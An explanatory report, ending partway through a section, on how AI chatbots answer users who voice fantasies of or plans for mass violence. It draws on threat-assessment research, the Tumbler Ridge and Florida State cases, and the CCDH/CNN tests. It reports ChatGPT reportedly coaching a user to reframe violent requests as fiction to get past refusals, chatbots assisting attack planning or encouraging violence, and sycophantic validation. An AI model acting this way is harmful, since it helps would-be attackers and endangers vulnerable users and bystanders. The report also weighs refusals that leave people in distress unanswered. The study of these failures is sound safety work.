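# How language models should respond when users rehearse or fantasize about mass violence

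## Violent fantasy, rehearsal and the replies a chatbot can give

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to reply to whatever a person types. Many people now confide in them, and Jankowicz (2026) calls them "therapists-by-default for millions" in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*. A few users tell a chatbot that they imagine committing mass violence, ask it for stories in which they do, or dwell on people who have carried it out. Mass violence here means attacks that aim to kill or injure several people, whatever the motive. How the model should reply to these users has become a public question. In December 2026 a coalition of American state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to expand the safeguards that keep people from planning gun violence with their services, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors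 want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

In an invented conversation, a teenager sends a chatbot five messages. He first says he keeps imagining everyone at his school dead. Next he asks for a story in which a student kills everyone at school. Then he says he admires a past attacker and asks what that person was like. In his fourth message, he puts his own school and classmates into the story. In the fifth, he says he has chosen a day.

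In hindsight, the conversation looks like a plan taking shape, but the chatbot has only one sentence to go on when it answers the opening message. A great many people could truthfully write such a sentence. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation* cites a study in which 68% of US undergraduates admitted to at least one homicidal thought in their lives.

### What the five messages contain

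Violent ideation is the broadest term for what the boy describes. It covers any thought of seriously harming other people, from a fleeting image to a settled wish. Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues (2025) note in *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* that such thoughts vary in intensity, detail, imagined motive and frequency, and that people typically imagine responding to a threat or humiliation, and less often an unprovoked attack. In the Zurich cohort they followed from primary school, violent ideation fell in both sexes between ages 17 and 20.

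Because the boy keeps imagining the scene, his message probably also describes a violent fantasy, which a person dwells on or returns to, with or without any wish to act. But unwanted intrusive thoughts also recur. Fernandez, Daffern and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of thought in *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts*, a survey of 412 adults, nearly all in Australia. Psychologists who study obsessive-compulsive disorder use the term "aggressive intrusive thoughts" for images of harm that distress the person who has them. Those who study violent offenders use "aggressive scripts" for imagined sequences that a person goes over to guide behaviour or manage a mood. In the survey, intrusive thoughts were associated with obsessive beliefs, while scripts were associated with approval of violence and brooding on revenge. Only the intrusive thoughts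 conflicted with people's sense of who they were.

The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is modest. Participants filled in questionnaires at one sitting, and the only measure of scripts was a question about how often they thought of hurting others. Someone horrified by such thoughts could also answer "several times a day". The content of a thought is therefore a poor guide to which kind it is. The person's feeling about it is a better guide, and the boy has not mentioned whether his thought frightens him. His answer could also change over time, since Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier work in which thoughts that at first felt alien came to feel like part of the self.

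Venting can also resemble rehearsal. Someone who has had a humiliating day may type that he wants everyone dead, feel better and forget it. The closest thing researchers measure is anger rumination, which means repeatedly going over something that caused anger, and it is hard to separate from rehearsal. Fernandez and colleagues report the argument that rumination involving plans for revenge is the same thing as some aggressive scripts, and that people rehearse other scripts in a calm and even pleasurable state. The presence or absence of anger in a message is therefore a poor guide to whether the user is rehearsing violence. Repetition with more detail each time is arguably a better sign, though a chatbot cannot detect it from a single message.

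Rehearsal means mentally practising an attack by going over it step by step in imagination, words or role-play. A story can serve this purpose, and if the chatbot wrote the one the boy asked for, it would be writing part of the fantasy itself. Yet a student who kills is also an established subject of novels and films. Crime fiction mostly concerns invented people, why they act and what follows. Once the boy asks for his own school and classmates, the story can also serve as a rehearsal set in a real building among real people. It may still be fiction, since writers often borrow from life, but fiction can also contain warning signs. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) quotes a 2000 FBI study of school violence that listed stories, essays, poems and drawings among the places where clues to an attack may surface.

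In the message about the past attacker, "What was he like?" is a historical question that a pupil could ask for an essay, but a threat assessor would notice the admiration. Threat assessors gather facts about a worrying person from several sources, judge the danger and manage it. *Summary of Proximal & Distal Warning Behaviors* (Deisinger, 2021) includes identifying with previous attackers under "identification", one of its warning signs. It separately lists fixation, a growing preoccupation with a person, a cause or a past attack that crowds out the rest of someone's life and typically comes with deteriorating work or friendships. One admiring question cannot establish fixation. That would take a comparison over weeks and some knowledge of how the boy is living.

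When he says he has chosen a day, he is describing planning, which Deisinger's summary classes as "pathway" behaviour, along with research, preparation and the attack itself. He could still be boasting, or the day could come from the story, whose student may also have picked one. If he means it, the statement is also leakage, which Meloy and O'Toole define as telling a third party of an intent to harm a target. This distinguishes leakage from a threat made directly to the target.

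It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a third party. The 2011 definition allows for means of communication that had not yet been invented, but it covers only leakage that professionals could discover before the act, and a chat that no one reads barely meets that condition. The older FBI definition was much looser and included clues to feelings and fantasies that may signal an attack, so the boy's first message might already count as leakage under it.

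The order of the messages also matters. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), discussing the company's own training, explains that a request that seems ordinary alone can mean something different alongside earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. If the boy had opened with the request for a story, most readers would have taken him for a teenager who liked horror. His first message makes that harder to assume.

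### Possible replies

A model can refuse content, which here would mean declining to write the story about the school while still talking with the boy. It can also refuse to engage, declining to discuss the subject or to talk with him at all. Engagement covers everything from asking what happened at school today to writing the story in full, so the term is imprecise by itself. De-escalation is a careful form of engagement that aims to lower a person's agitation and the risk of harm. Redirection steers him towards human help, such as a crisis line, a relative or a school counsellor. The model or the application around it can also end the chat, so that he can't write any more in that conversation.

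OpenAI may also act on a conversation separately from the chatbot's reply. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes human reviewers who examine flagged conversations. The company may then ban the account, alert a teenager's parent if the two have linked their accounts, or notify the police of an imminent and credible risk.

A chatbot can combine most of these replies. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions and tactics while still discussing violence with people who have historical, educational or preventive reasons to ask. Its later update on context describes a model that refuses a request, de-escalates and guides the person towards support. In response to the message in which he names his classmates, a chatbot might decline to put real people into the story, say that something at school seems to be hurting him badly, ask what happened, and ask which adult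 he could talk to tonight. This would combine refusal of content, validation, engagement and redirection in perhaps four sentences. Ending the chat is harder to combine with the other replies because they all have to come before it.

His age also matters to the choice. OpenAI's safeguards for users under 18 call for extra care in areas including dangerous activities and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

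### What a reply supplies

Any reply at least shows the person that someone or something has read the message. Most of the argument concerns four things the person might take from a reply: information, validation, narrative and attention.

Information matters most clearly when it would help someone carry out an attack. Facts about a past attacker are a less obvious case, but they may give an admirer a pattern to copy. Information may also have an emotional effect. A threat assessor with psychiatric expertise told Mother Jones that technical answers give insecure people "a feeling of power", an impression he drew from about half a dozen recent cases. A crisis line number is also information, as is an accurate account of what an attack did to the families.

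Validating a feeling means acknowledging that it is real and understandable, which differs from endorsing what the person wants to do. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) classified 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It used one label for chatbot messages that acknowledged the emotions behind a violent impulse, and others for messages that discouraged violence or helped with it. The distinction is harder to maintain in conversation. A boy who feels unheard may stop talking, but if he has just described his classmates dead, "you have every right to be furious" can easily sound like approval.

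A narrative turns a vague fantasy into a scene with an order of events, and it can cast the reader as its hero. Moore and colleagues write that talking about thoughts of harming others can help patients, but that explicitly indulging in the fantasy may not help and could make things worse. They offer this as a clinical caution and did not test it with their logs. A story can also dwell on grief and consequences, which private fantasies may leave out. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization among its values, and a request for such a story brings them into conflict.

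Every reply also gives the user attention, so its effect is easy to overlook. Eisner and colleagues found that boys whose teachers had rated them as isolated between the ages of 7 and 11 reported somewhat more violent ideation at 17 to 24. The association is modest and does not show that company would have helped, but such a boy may well lack a listener. But if the chatbot's replies become livelier and more generous whenever he brings up killing, he may learn to bring it up more often.

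### How a chatbot differs from other listeners

A chatbot writes for one reader and adapts its replies to his, whereas a newspaper prints the same words for everyone. Newspaper editors decide once how much to say about an attacker, and readers can see that decision and object to it. A commentary published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, similarly contrasts chatbots with films. It considers a chatbot far more likely than a film to move someone towards violence, though it calls such cases exceedingly rare.

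On social media a stranger may notice an alarming post and report it, but most chatbot activity is visible only to the company, as Mother Jones points out. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, describes a cluster of violent extremist incidents in 2025 and 2026 in which AI's involvement was invisible in nearly every case. A former reviewer of ChatGPT messages felt that she was reading people's diaries, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. The same privacy may lead users to disclose things they would tell no one else, which is why NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* asks what should happen when a chatbot picks up signs of planning before anyone has made a public threat.

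A chatbot is available at any hour, while a friend who can keep a secret still has to sleep, and may lose patience or get scared and tell someone. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, described the result to Mother Jones as "facilitated fixation," in which vulnerable people looking for validation now have ready access to a tool that can also help them research and plan.

A friend may also say "stop it", whereas chatbots tend to agree with and flatter their users, a tendency called sycophancy. Moore and colleagues found signs of it in more than 70% of the chatbot messages in their logs, but the logs came from people who had reported harm, so the figure doesn't show how common sycophancy is in ordinary use. It may get worse as a conversation goes on. Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* cites studies in which safeguards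 broke down in longer conversations and sycophancy became more common.

Users invite the comparison with a therapist, which is only partly apt. Both conversations are private, but a therapist has training, colleagues to consult, notes from earlier sessions and, in many places, a duty to act when a patient threatens someone. She can also see whether the patient is shaking or smiling. The chatbot has only the text the user types, which gives it at most what Mother Jones calls a partial picture of the user's behaviour and circumstances. It cannot tell whether a student has eaten lunch alone all term or has two friends laughing behind his chair.

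### Where opinions divide

People hold broadly four views on how a model should respond in these conversations. Some think it should refuse and end the conversation, so that a possible attacker gets nothing from it. Others want it to keep talking and calm the user, because ending the chat leaves them alone with the fantasy. A third group wants the model to bring in other people, because only someone who can observe the user's life can judge the danger and act on it. A fourth thinks the model should not intervene over dark thoughts or violent fiction, because imagining a crime is not a crime or, for most people, a step towards one.

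Three factual questions underlie the disagreement. Does rehearsing violence in words make a person more likely to commit it? Do details of past attacks lead to new ones, an effect researchers call contagion? Can a model distinguish a fantasy from a plan using only what someone has typed?

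## What chatbots have said to people who talk about mass violence

Only the AI companies can see most chats, so everyone else has to learn how chatbots answer people like the boy from conversations that surfaced after attacks, tests in which researchers posed as dangerous users, and logs that unhappy users handed over. The attack with the fullest public record took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old who had used ChatGPT killed eight people in February 2026.

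### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review system flagged a user who had been describing gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT at length. The account went to human reviewers, and a group of staff debated whether to tell the police. Employees urged the company's leaders to do so, according to Christian's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*, which summarizes the Wall Street Journal's first report on the case. The leaders decided the account did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. The company banned the account but did not contact the police.

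OpenAI has confirmed the main steps. About two weeks after the attack, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not identified credible and imminent planning from what it could see at the time (O'Leary, 2026). She added that OpenAI would report the same account today under its revised criteria. Her letter does not describe the messages, so we can't tell from it whether the employees who wanted to call the police judged them better than their leaders did.

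The banned user kept access to ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting people who return after a ban missed. On 10 February 2026 the user killed two family members at home, then five children and an educator at a secondary school, and died by suicide. OpenAI found the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

Warning signs had appeared elsewhere before they appeared in ChatGPT. Mother Jones describes a history of suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospitalization and heavy involvement with violent and extremist material online. Police had visited the home in 2023, and at one point they had confiscated guns there and later returned them. Police therefore already had some reason to worry by June 2025, and it is hard to know whether a report from OpenAI that month would have changed anything.

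The lawsuits allege more than OpenAI admits. The family of a critically wounded child alleged that ChatGPT gave the attacker "information, guidance, and assistance" and acted as a counsellor, confidant and ally, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Victims' families filed seven suits in April, and survivors filed 30 more in September, The New York Times (2026) reported. The survivors contend that OpenAI should have told the police when it closed the account, and OpenAI does not dispute the events behind this complaint. Their suits also allege that ChatGPT induced the attack, according to The Guardian (2026). This is much harder to prove because it depends on what the attacker would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI responded to the April suits by citing a "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools to help commit violence, and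 told NPR (2026) that it had already strengthened its safeguards.

### What ChatGPT replied

For seven months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the public knew that the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT had alarmed OpenAI's staff, but not what the chatbot had replied. In September 2026, Mother Jones published what it presented as extracts, without disclosing its sources. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) called the exchanges "alleged". OpenAI did not respond to the agency's requests for comment, and the Mother Jones journalist was still seeking answers from the company, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). The police would say only that every company they had asked for data had complied.

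The extracts show ChatGPT refusing requests and later complying. OpenAI closed the user's first account over requests about mass killings at a real, famous location, according to the summary in The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). On the second account, ChatGPT reportedly advised the user to present such scenes as fictional. "You can still be twisted," it wrote, according to *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026). "Just be clever about it." When the user later framed a question as hypothetical, ChatGPT gave a graphic answer about violence in a classroom.

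In December, The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) reported that the attacker had used dozens of chats to plan violence and to role-play or imagine mass shootings, and had pushed past ChatGPT's refusals. Because a second newsroom reached a similar conclusion, the September extracts are less likely to be a one-off exchange or a fabrication.

If the extracts are accurate, ChatGPT refused to answer and then advised the user on how to get an answer, which helped the user more than a plain refusal would have. It also seems to have reacted more to the wording of a request than to the person making it. Such a safeguard would block the boy's fourth message, which names his school, but allow his second, which doesn't, even though his first message is relevant to both.

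Most people who say they are writing a story are telling the truth, so the word "fiction" isn't suspicious in itself. Journalists chose these extracts from a much larger body of chats because they were alarming. The extracts are good evidence that ChatGPT could answer a future attacker this way, but they don't show how often its refusals held or whether the attacker acted on anything it wrote.

In April 2026, after the attack, a reporter simulated planning a mass shooting with ChatGPT. The chatbot resisted at first, then gave extensive help, and finally refused again, all in about 20 minutes, according to Mother Jones (2026). This was only one conversation, but it suggests that a chatbot's first refusal doesn't reliably predict how it will respond later in the same conversation.

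### Florida State and other cases

In April 2025, a shooting at Florida State University killed two people and injured six. WCTV, a local television station, later obtained the accused man's ChatGPT conversations from a state's attorney's office. According to Mother Jones, he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters in the legal system. Three minutes before the shooting began, he asked a practical question about a weapon, and ChatGPT answered it and offered to tailor the answer further.

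OpenAI said that after learning of the shooting, it identified an account it believed to be the suspect's and passed the information to the police. Florida's attorney general has since opened an investigation into the company.

The two cases expose different weaknesses. In Tumbler Ridge, the user talked about violence so much that OpenAI's own system detected it, and the dispute is over what the chatbot and the company did next. In Florida, the user's last question could have come from a nervous beginner at a shooting range, and it looks alarming only when read with the earlier messages. A chatbot that handled every violent fantasy with great care might still have answered it.

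A lawsuit against Google alleges that its chatbot, Gemini, led a Florida man toward violence rather than only agreeing with a violent idea he had brought to it. The suit says that Gemini exploited the man's emotional attachment to it and sent him on delusional missions, and that during one of them he was armed and close to carrying out a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport. It also alleges that Gemini encouraged his suicide. Google replied that its safeguards "generally perform well" but that AI models are not perfect.

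### The test by CCDH and CNN

In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to compare how different chatbots respond, which court cases and leaked chats can't show. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes how researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots with 18 scenarios, including school shootings, knife attacks, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The researchers added clues to the supposed user's motives, such as racist remarks or the slang of online misogynists, to see whether the chatbots would take them into account. The tests produced 720 responses.

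The chatbots gave some assistance in about three-quarters of their responses. They refused directly in roughly 19% and discouraged the user from violence in about 12%. Perplexity assisted in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika assisted in more than half of theirs. Snapchat's My AI refused in 54% of its responses and Anthropic's Claude in 68%. Claude discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its responses.

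Claude differed from the other chatbots more than the averages show. If each chatbot supplied a tenth of the responses, Claude accounts for nearly eight percentage points of the 12% average discouragement rate, and the other nine discouraged the user about 5% of the time on average. On the same assumption, the eight chatbots other than Claude and My AI refused about 8% of the time on average.

My AI refused in most of its responses, but Engadget reports that only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. A bare refusal withholds the information but gives a teenager no reason to stop. Claude discouraged violence more often than it refused, so at least some of its responses must have argued against violence without refusing outright.

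Some of the worst replies did more than answer a question. Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases, according to Security Management. DeepSeek ended one exchange with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" and then gave detailed advice. The Copilot reply is arguably the most informative, because the model's stated caution did not change the rest of its response.

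OpenAI objected that the test conflates different kinds of response, and the published examples partly support this. ChatGPT supplied maps of a high school campus, which a visitor might need, while Gemini gave a user discussing attacks on synagogues information on what would make an attack deadlier. A single assistance rate counts both the same way. But the user who got the maps had shown an interest in school violence, and the test was designed to find out whether chatbots would take such clues into account. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the finding that most products ignored the clues.

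CCDH also had a view of the right answer before it ran the test. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that the requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal." That standard suits a user who asks for targets and tactics, but it is less obviously right for the boy's first message, which asks for nothing. Gizmodo found the results surprising but limited in scope and statistical rigour. About 72 responses per chatbot are enough to show that Claude and Meta AI behave differently, but too few to establish how either handles one particular kind of attack. The companies have also released newer models since late 2025, so the figures describe products that many people no longer use.

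### Replies to violent thoughts

Unlike CCDH's invented users, most people who mention violent thoughts probably don't want help with an attack, so research on mental health crises offers a better comparison for the boy's opening message. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) drew 2,046 messages from public mental-health datasets and sorted them into six kinds of crisis, including violent thoughts, plus a category for no crisis. They gave every message to five language models three times, producing more than 30,000 replies. Another model graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using a protocol designed by psychologists and other experts. The researchers had first checked candidate graders against experts' ratings.

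Several models were generally reliable when a user openly disclosed a crisis. Inappropriate and harmful replies were concentrated in self-harm and suicidal ideation, so violent thoughts do not appear to be the area of greatest failure. GPT-5 nano and a version of DeepSeek rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast did so much more often. All five handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly, relied on stock phrases and often misjudged the user's situation.

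The weakness with ambiguous messages matters most here because the boy's first three messages are all ambiguous. A stock reply with a helpline number might get an acceptable score as an answer to "I keep imagining everyone at my school dead" and still fail to address what he meant.

The study's category of violent thoughts is also broad. It includes urges, fantasies and ideas of revenge, as well as the fear of losing control, as in the example "I imagine hurting people and it scares me." Someone who writes that may well have intrusive thoughts and need reassurance, whereas a person who enjoys the thought needs a different reply. A model could do well overall in this category by being kind to frightened people, yet respond badly to the few who are not frightened. The test also used single messages, whereas the chatbot in the Tumbler Ridge chats stopped refusing after repeated pressure.

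### Violent thoughts in real conversations

Real conversations are harder to come by. Moore and colleagues gathered chat logs from 19 people who reported harm, which are valuable because neither researchers nor a reporter scripted them. The team used a language model to search the logs for messages in which users expressed thoughts, desires or plans to harm others, and it flagged 133. Two researchers read them all and kept 82, rejecting more than a third as false alarms.

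After these 82 messages, the chatbot validated the user's feelings in 59.6% of cases, discouraged violence in 16.7%, and encouraged the user's violent thoughts in 33.3%. Each rate appears to be the share of cases in which that kind of reply occurred at least once in the next three messages, which is how the researchers define the rates in a neighbouring chart. That would explain why they add up to more than 100%, since the same exchange could include both sympathy for the user's anger and encouragement to act on it.

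The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence: a third in the introduction and chart caption, and 17% in the text of the results. It also gives 17% as the rate at which chatbots *discouraged* violence, so someone probably copied the wrong figure into the text. The 17% could instead describe a narrower measure, such as replies that gave practical help, but the wording doesn't suggest one. A third is the better figure to use, though some doubt remains.

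When users in the same logs expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot validated their feelings in 66.2% of cases, about as often as it did when users expressed violent thoughts. But it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, more than three times the rate for violence. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Developers had by then faced lawsuits over users' suicides and had worked on how their models respond to suicidal users, which may account for part of the gap.

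One exchange shows how validation can turn into endorsement. A user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and said that if he still wanted to "burn them" after that, he should do it with her beside him. A crisis worker might also propose a delay, but the chatbot did so while going along with a story in which the killing was justified.

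These percentages come from a very unusual group of 19 users, all of whom showed signs of delusion. The four who gave their ages were all adults. When the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. A few users may have written most of the 82 messages. The researchers counted threats against anyone, so only some of the messages, perhaps a small minority, concerned mass violence.

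### From replies to effects

These sources record only the text of conversations. CCDH's 13-year-old users were fictional, so its tests could not show whether the answers made anyone more or less dangerous. A real attacker might have learned nothing new from a response that counted as assistance, or might have turned to another chatbot after a refusal. To measure the effect of a reply, researchers would have to follow real people after different replies. Moore and colleagues call for long-term studies of chatbot harm that take care not to injure the participants.

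The attacks have the opposite limitation. The people and the violence were real, but the chats became public because of the violence. Suppose that 10,000 people told a chatbot about violent fantasies last year, that it encouraged a third of them, and that one of the 10,000 went on to kill. Reporters would obtain that one person's log. If it contained encouragement, the encouragement would look like the cause, although more than 3,000 others had read something similar and hurt no one. To learn whether encouragement mattered, researchers would have to compare how often attacks followed when the chatbot had encouraged the user and when it had not. With so few attacks, even the companies might struggle to tell.

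Nobody has published the numbers needed to estimate how common these conversations are. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT has more than 800 million users and handles over 2.5 billion queries a day. A person familiar with its safety work told Mother Jones that flagged accounts make up a tiny fraction of the activity, but at that scale a tiny fraction can still be many people. Threat assessors report a growing number of high-risk cases involving chatbots, but they see only people whom someone has already found worrying. One assessor said that most of the half-dozen such cases he had seen involved possible violence at corporate workplaces, where the terms of business accounts usually prevent the AI company from seeing the chats.

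Conversations that went well are missing too. If a chatbot calmed someone down or persuaded them to talk to a relative, there was no police file or lawsuit for a reporter to quote. Moore and colleagues suggest that companies share anonymized records with independent researchers, including borderline conversations after which nobody reported any harm.

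## The view that a model should refuse and end the conversation

People who favour refusal want a model to decline any request that feeds a fantasy of mass violence, and to end the conversation if the user keeps asking. They generalize from cases like that of the Tumbler Ridge attacker, to whom ChatGPT explained how to get round its own refusals. It could not have done this if it had already ended the conversation.

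Few people hold this view in full. Imran Ahmed of CCDH called for total refusal, but he was writing about users who had asked for help with attacks. Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, the group behind the December letters to AI companies, comes fairly close. The 21 signatories, including all five of New York City's district attorneys, complained that many platforms "continually neglect to flag or terminate" chats with clear red flags, ABC News reported. They want chatbots to block information that could facilitate gun violence. If a user shows an interest in firearms along with violent or suicidal intent, they want the chatbot to switch to a "crisis protocol" that the user could not undo by reframing the conversation or calling it role play. But the prosecutors would not rely on refusal alone, because they also want human reviewers to read high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious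 threats to the police or mental health crisis teams.

### The case for refusing

A model that refuses doesn't give a possible attacker useful facts, a scene to rehearse or approval. Approval may be the hardest of these to find elsewhere. A lonely teenager may find the same facts in a library book, but he won't find approval of his own idea there. The prosecutors argue that chatbots mirror what people type and so can validate an impulse to harm others.

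Refusal also seems to do little harm. If a model refuses a million requests for stories about school shootings, nearly everyone who asked misses out on a story and may be annoyed, but one of them might have used the story to prepare for an attack. Most people would accept a million small annoyances to prevent one school shooting, even if nobody can tell which user was dangerous. This reasoning depends on refusal never making an attack more likely, which critics dispute.

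Supporters also value a rule that is hard to get around by asking repeatedly. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, and each rewording counts as an independent attempt. A user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer at least once. If the chat ends after three attempts, the chance falls to about 14%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a user who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than this, but ending the chat gives the user less time to learn.

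Finally, a model can refuse without judging what the user intends. A novelist and an attacker who make the same request get the same reply, so a cover story doesn't help the attacker.

### From withheld details to a ban

Refusals can restrict the user a little or a lot. The mildest kind is to discuss a subject but withhold details that would help someone carry out an attack, which is ChatGPT's usual approach to violence under OpenAI's April 2026 policy. On 30 October, the company announced that ChatGPT would be more cautious with any information a user could misuse if their recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This seems well suited to cases like the Florida State shooting, where the warning signs came earlier.

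The new limits apply to teenagers even without warning signs. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will stop giving them practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless. OpenAI estimates who is under 18 from signals such as behaviour, and adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through an outside company. Teenagers can still ask ChatGPT how to prevent or de-escalate violence and how to find support.

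A stricter model refuses to discuss the subject at all. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using its products to promote any act of violence or glorify graphic violence. A story that celebrated a school shooting could break these rules even if it contained nothing an attacker could use.

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken nearly opposite positions on ending the chat, which goes further than refusing. OpenAI's October measures allow ChatGPT to end a chat automatically when the user shows signs of fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) introduced a similar ability, mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare that abusive chats could harm. Claude was to end a chat only when the user asked it to or, as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed. Anthropic also directed Claude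 not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming himself or others. ChatGPT could therefore end a chat with a boy fixated on killing his classmates, while Claude would be expected to continue it if the danger seemed imminent.

Anthropic was addressing persistent abuse and treated danger to people as an exception. OpenAI was responding to public pressure over violence and treated fixation as the reason to act. The difference still matters because both companies had to decide whether a dangerous person is better off with the chat open or closed.

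OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after ending several chats for fixation, and its most severe measure is a ban. Under the April policy, it may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones, though he can appeal. The company describes most bans as a matter between itself and the user. Since July, it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and in October it was still working on a similar alert for pauses. Anthropic may warn a user, slow or limit his access, suspend him or remove him.

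Part of the case for refusal doesn't apply to the harsher measures. A model can withhold weapons information without knowing anything about the person, but to end a chat for fixation it must judge that he is fixated, which is hard to do from text alone. Bot Mutiny noted that OpenAI did not define its warning signs when it announced the measures, and that it acknowledged it was still working on how to recognize them reliably. The company also gave no figures for chats ended or accounts paused, though its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, may include some.

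### Disclosures that go unanswered

Someone who tells a chatbot about violent thoughts may be looking for help, and a refusal leaves him without an answer. The most careful test of this objection concerns suicide. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They used 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, 1,500 from a social-media dataset on self-harm, and 243 from X.

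Every model answered every post under four conditions, with a label alone, a protocol alone, both, or neither. The label identified what the post contained, such as self-harm or loneliness. The protocol, which the clinicians on the team helped write, gave instructions for three levels of concern. At the highest level, the model was to put immediate safety first and connect the person with crisis services and people they trusted. At the lowest, it was to respond with empathy and avoid unnecessary alarm.

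Another model, GPT-5 nano, judged the replies without being shown which model had written them or under which condition. It recorded whether each reply refused to engage and checked it for 29 possible faults, including inattention to the person, stigma and false information.

Without help, only three models refused often enough to matter. Phi-4-mini refused most often, turning down 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the collection. Faulty replies were much more common than refusals, so most of the danger came from models that engaged but did so badly. On the Reddit posts, the judge found at least one fault in 18% to 64% of replies, depending on the model.

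With labels, the models refused less often, but their replies were no safer. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Some models started recommending irrelevant or unreliable services, or pushing people towards emergency help they didn't seem to need. The protocol alone worked far better, significantly reducing faults in 22 of 24 comparisons across models and collections. It also reduced refusals by the models that had refused most. With both the label and the protocol, faults on the Reddit posts fell to between 2% and 3% of replies.

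The researchers then interfered with refusal inside two of the models. A language model represents text as lists of numbers, and earlier work had found that many models' refusals depend on one direction in the space of those numbers. Goel and colleagues located this direction by averaging a model's internal activity over ordinary harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. They left suicide out of these examples, yet the direction still predicted which suicidal posts the models would refuse. A model may therefore refuse a person in distress through the same mechanism it uses to refuse someone who wants help with a crime, though the researchers caution that this does not prove it mistakes one for the other.

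Removing the direction almost eliminated explicit refusals, but the replies generally got worse. In a sample of Reddit posts chosen to include many that the models had refused, the share of faulty replies rose from 45% to 71% in Phi-4-mini and from 48% to 72% in Llama. Mentions of suicide risk also became less common in both models' replies.

A less prominent result gives some support to refusal. In one experiment, researchers gave Phi-4-mini the clinicians' protocol but artificially restored its tendency to refuse. It then refused 47% of the time on posts from the self-harm dataset, more than it had with no help, yet the judge found faults in only about 10% of its replies, compared with 35% before. Nearly all the replies named the risk. A reply can apparently decline to go further and still acknowledge what the person has disclosed, which is roughly what a careful defender of refusal would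 want.

All of this concerns suicide. The study scored replies to single posts and didn't follow the people who wrote them, so it can't show whether any reply kept someone alive. The protocol also instructs models to do things the scoring rewards, such as acknowledging the disclosure, which probably accounts for part of its success. The comparison with violence is weakest when the user asks for content. A suicidal person who describes his despair usually hasn't asked for anything dangerous, but the boy who describes his dead classmates soon asks for a story about them. Goel and colleagues would keep firm limits on instructions for self-harm, but they object to extending those limits to the distress around the request.

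### Wording and grievance

Refusal could also make a resentful person angrier. A boy who feels that everyone has rejected him may feel rejected by the chatbot too. If even one in a million refused users carried out an attack because of the refusal, the same calculation that made refusal seem to do little harm would count against it.

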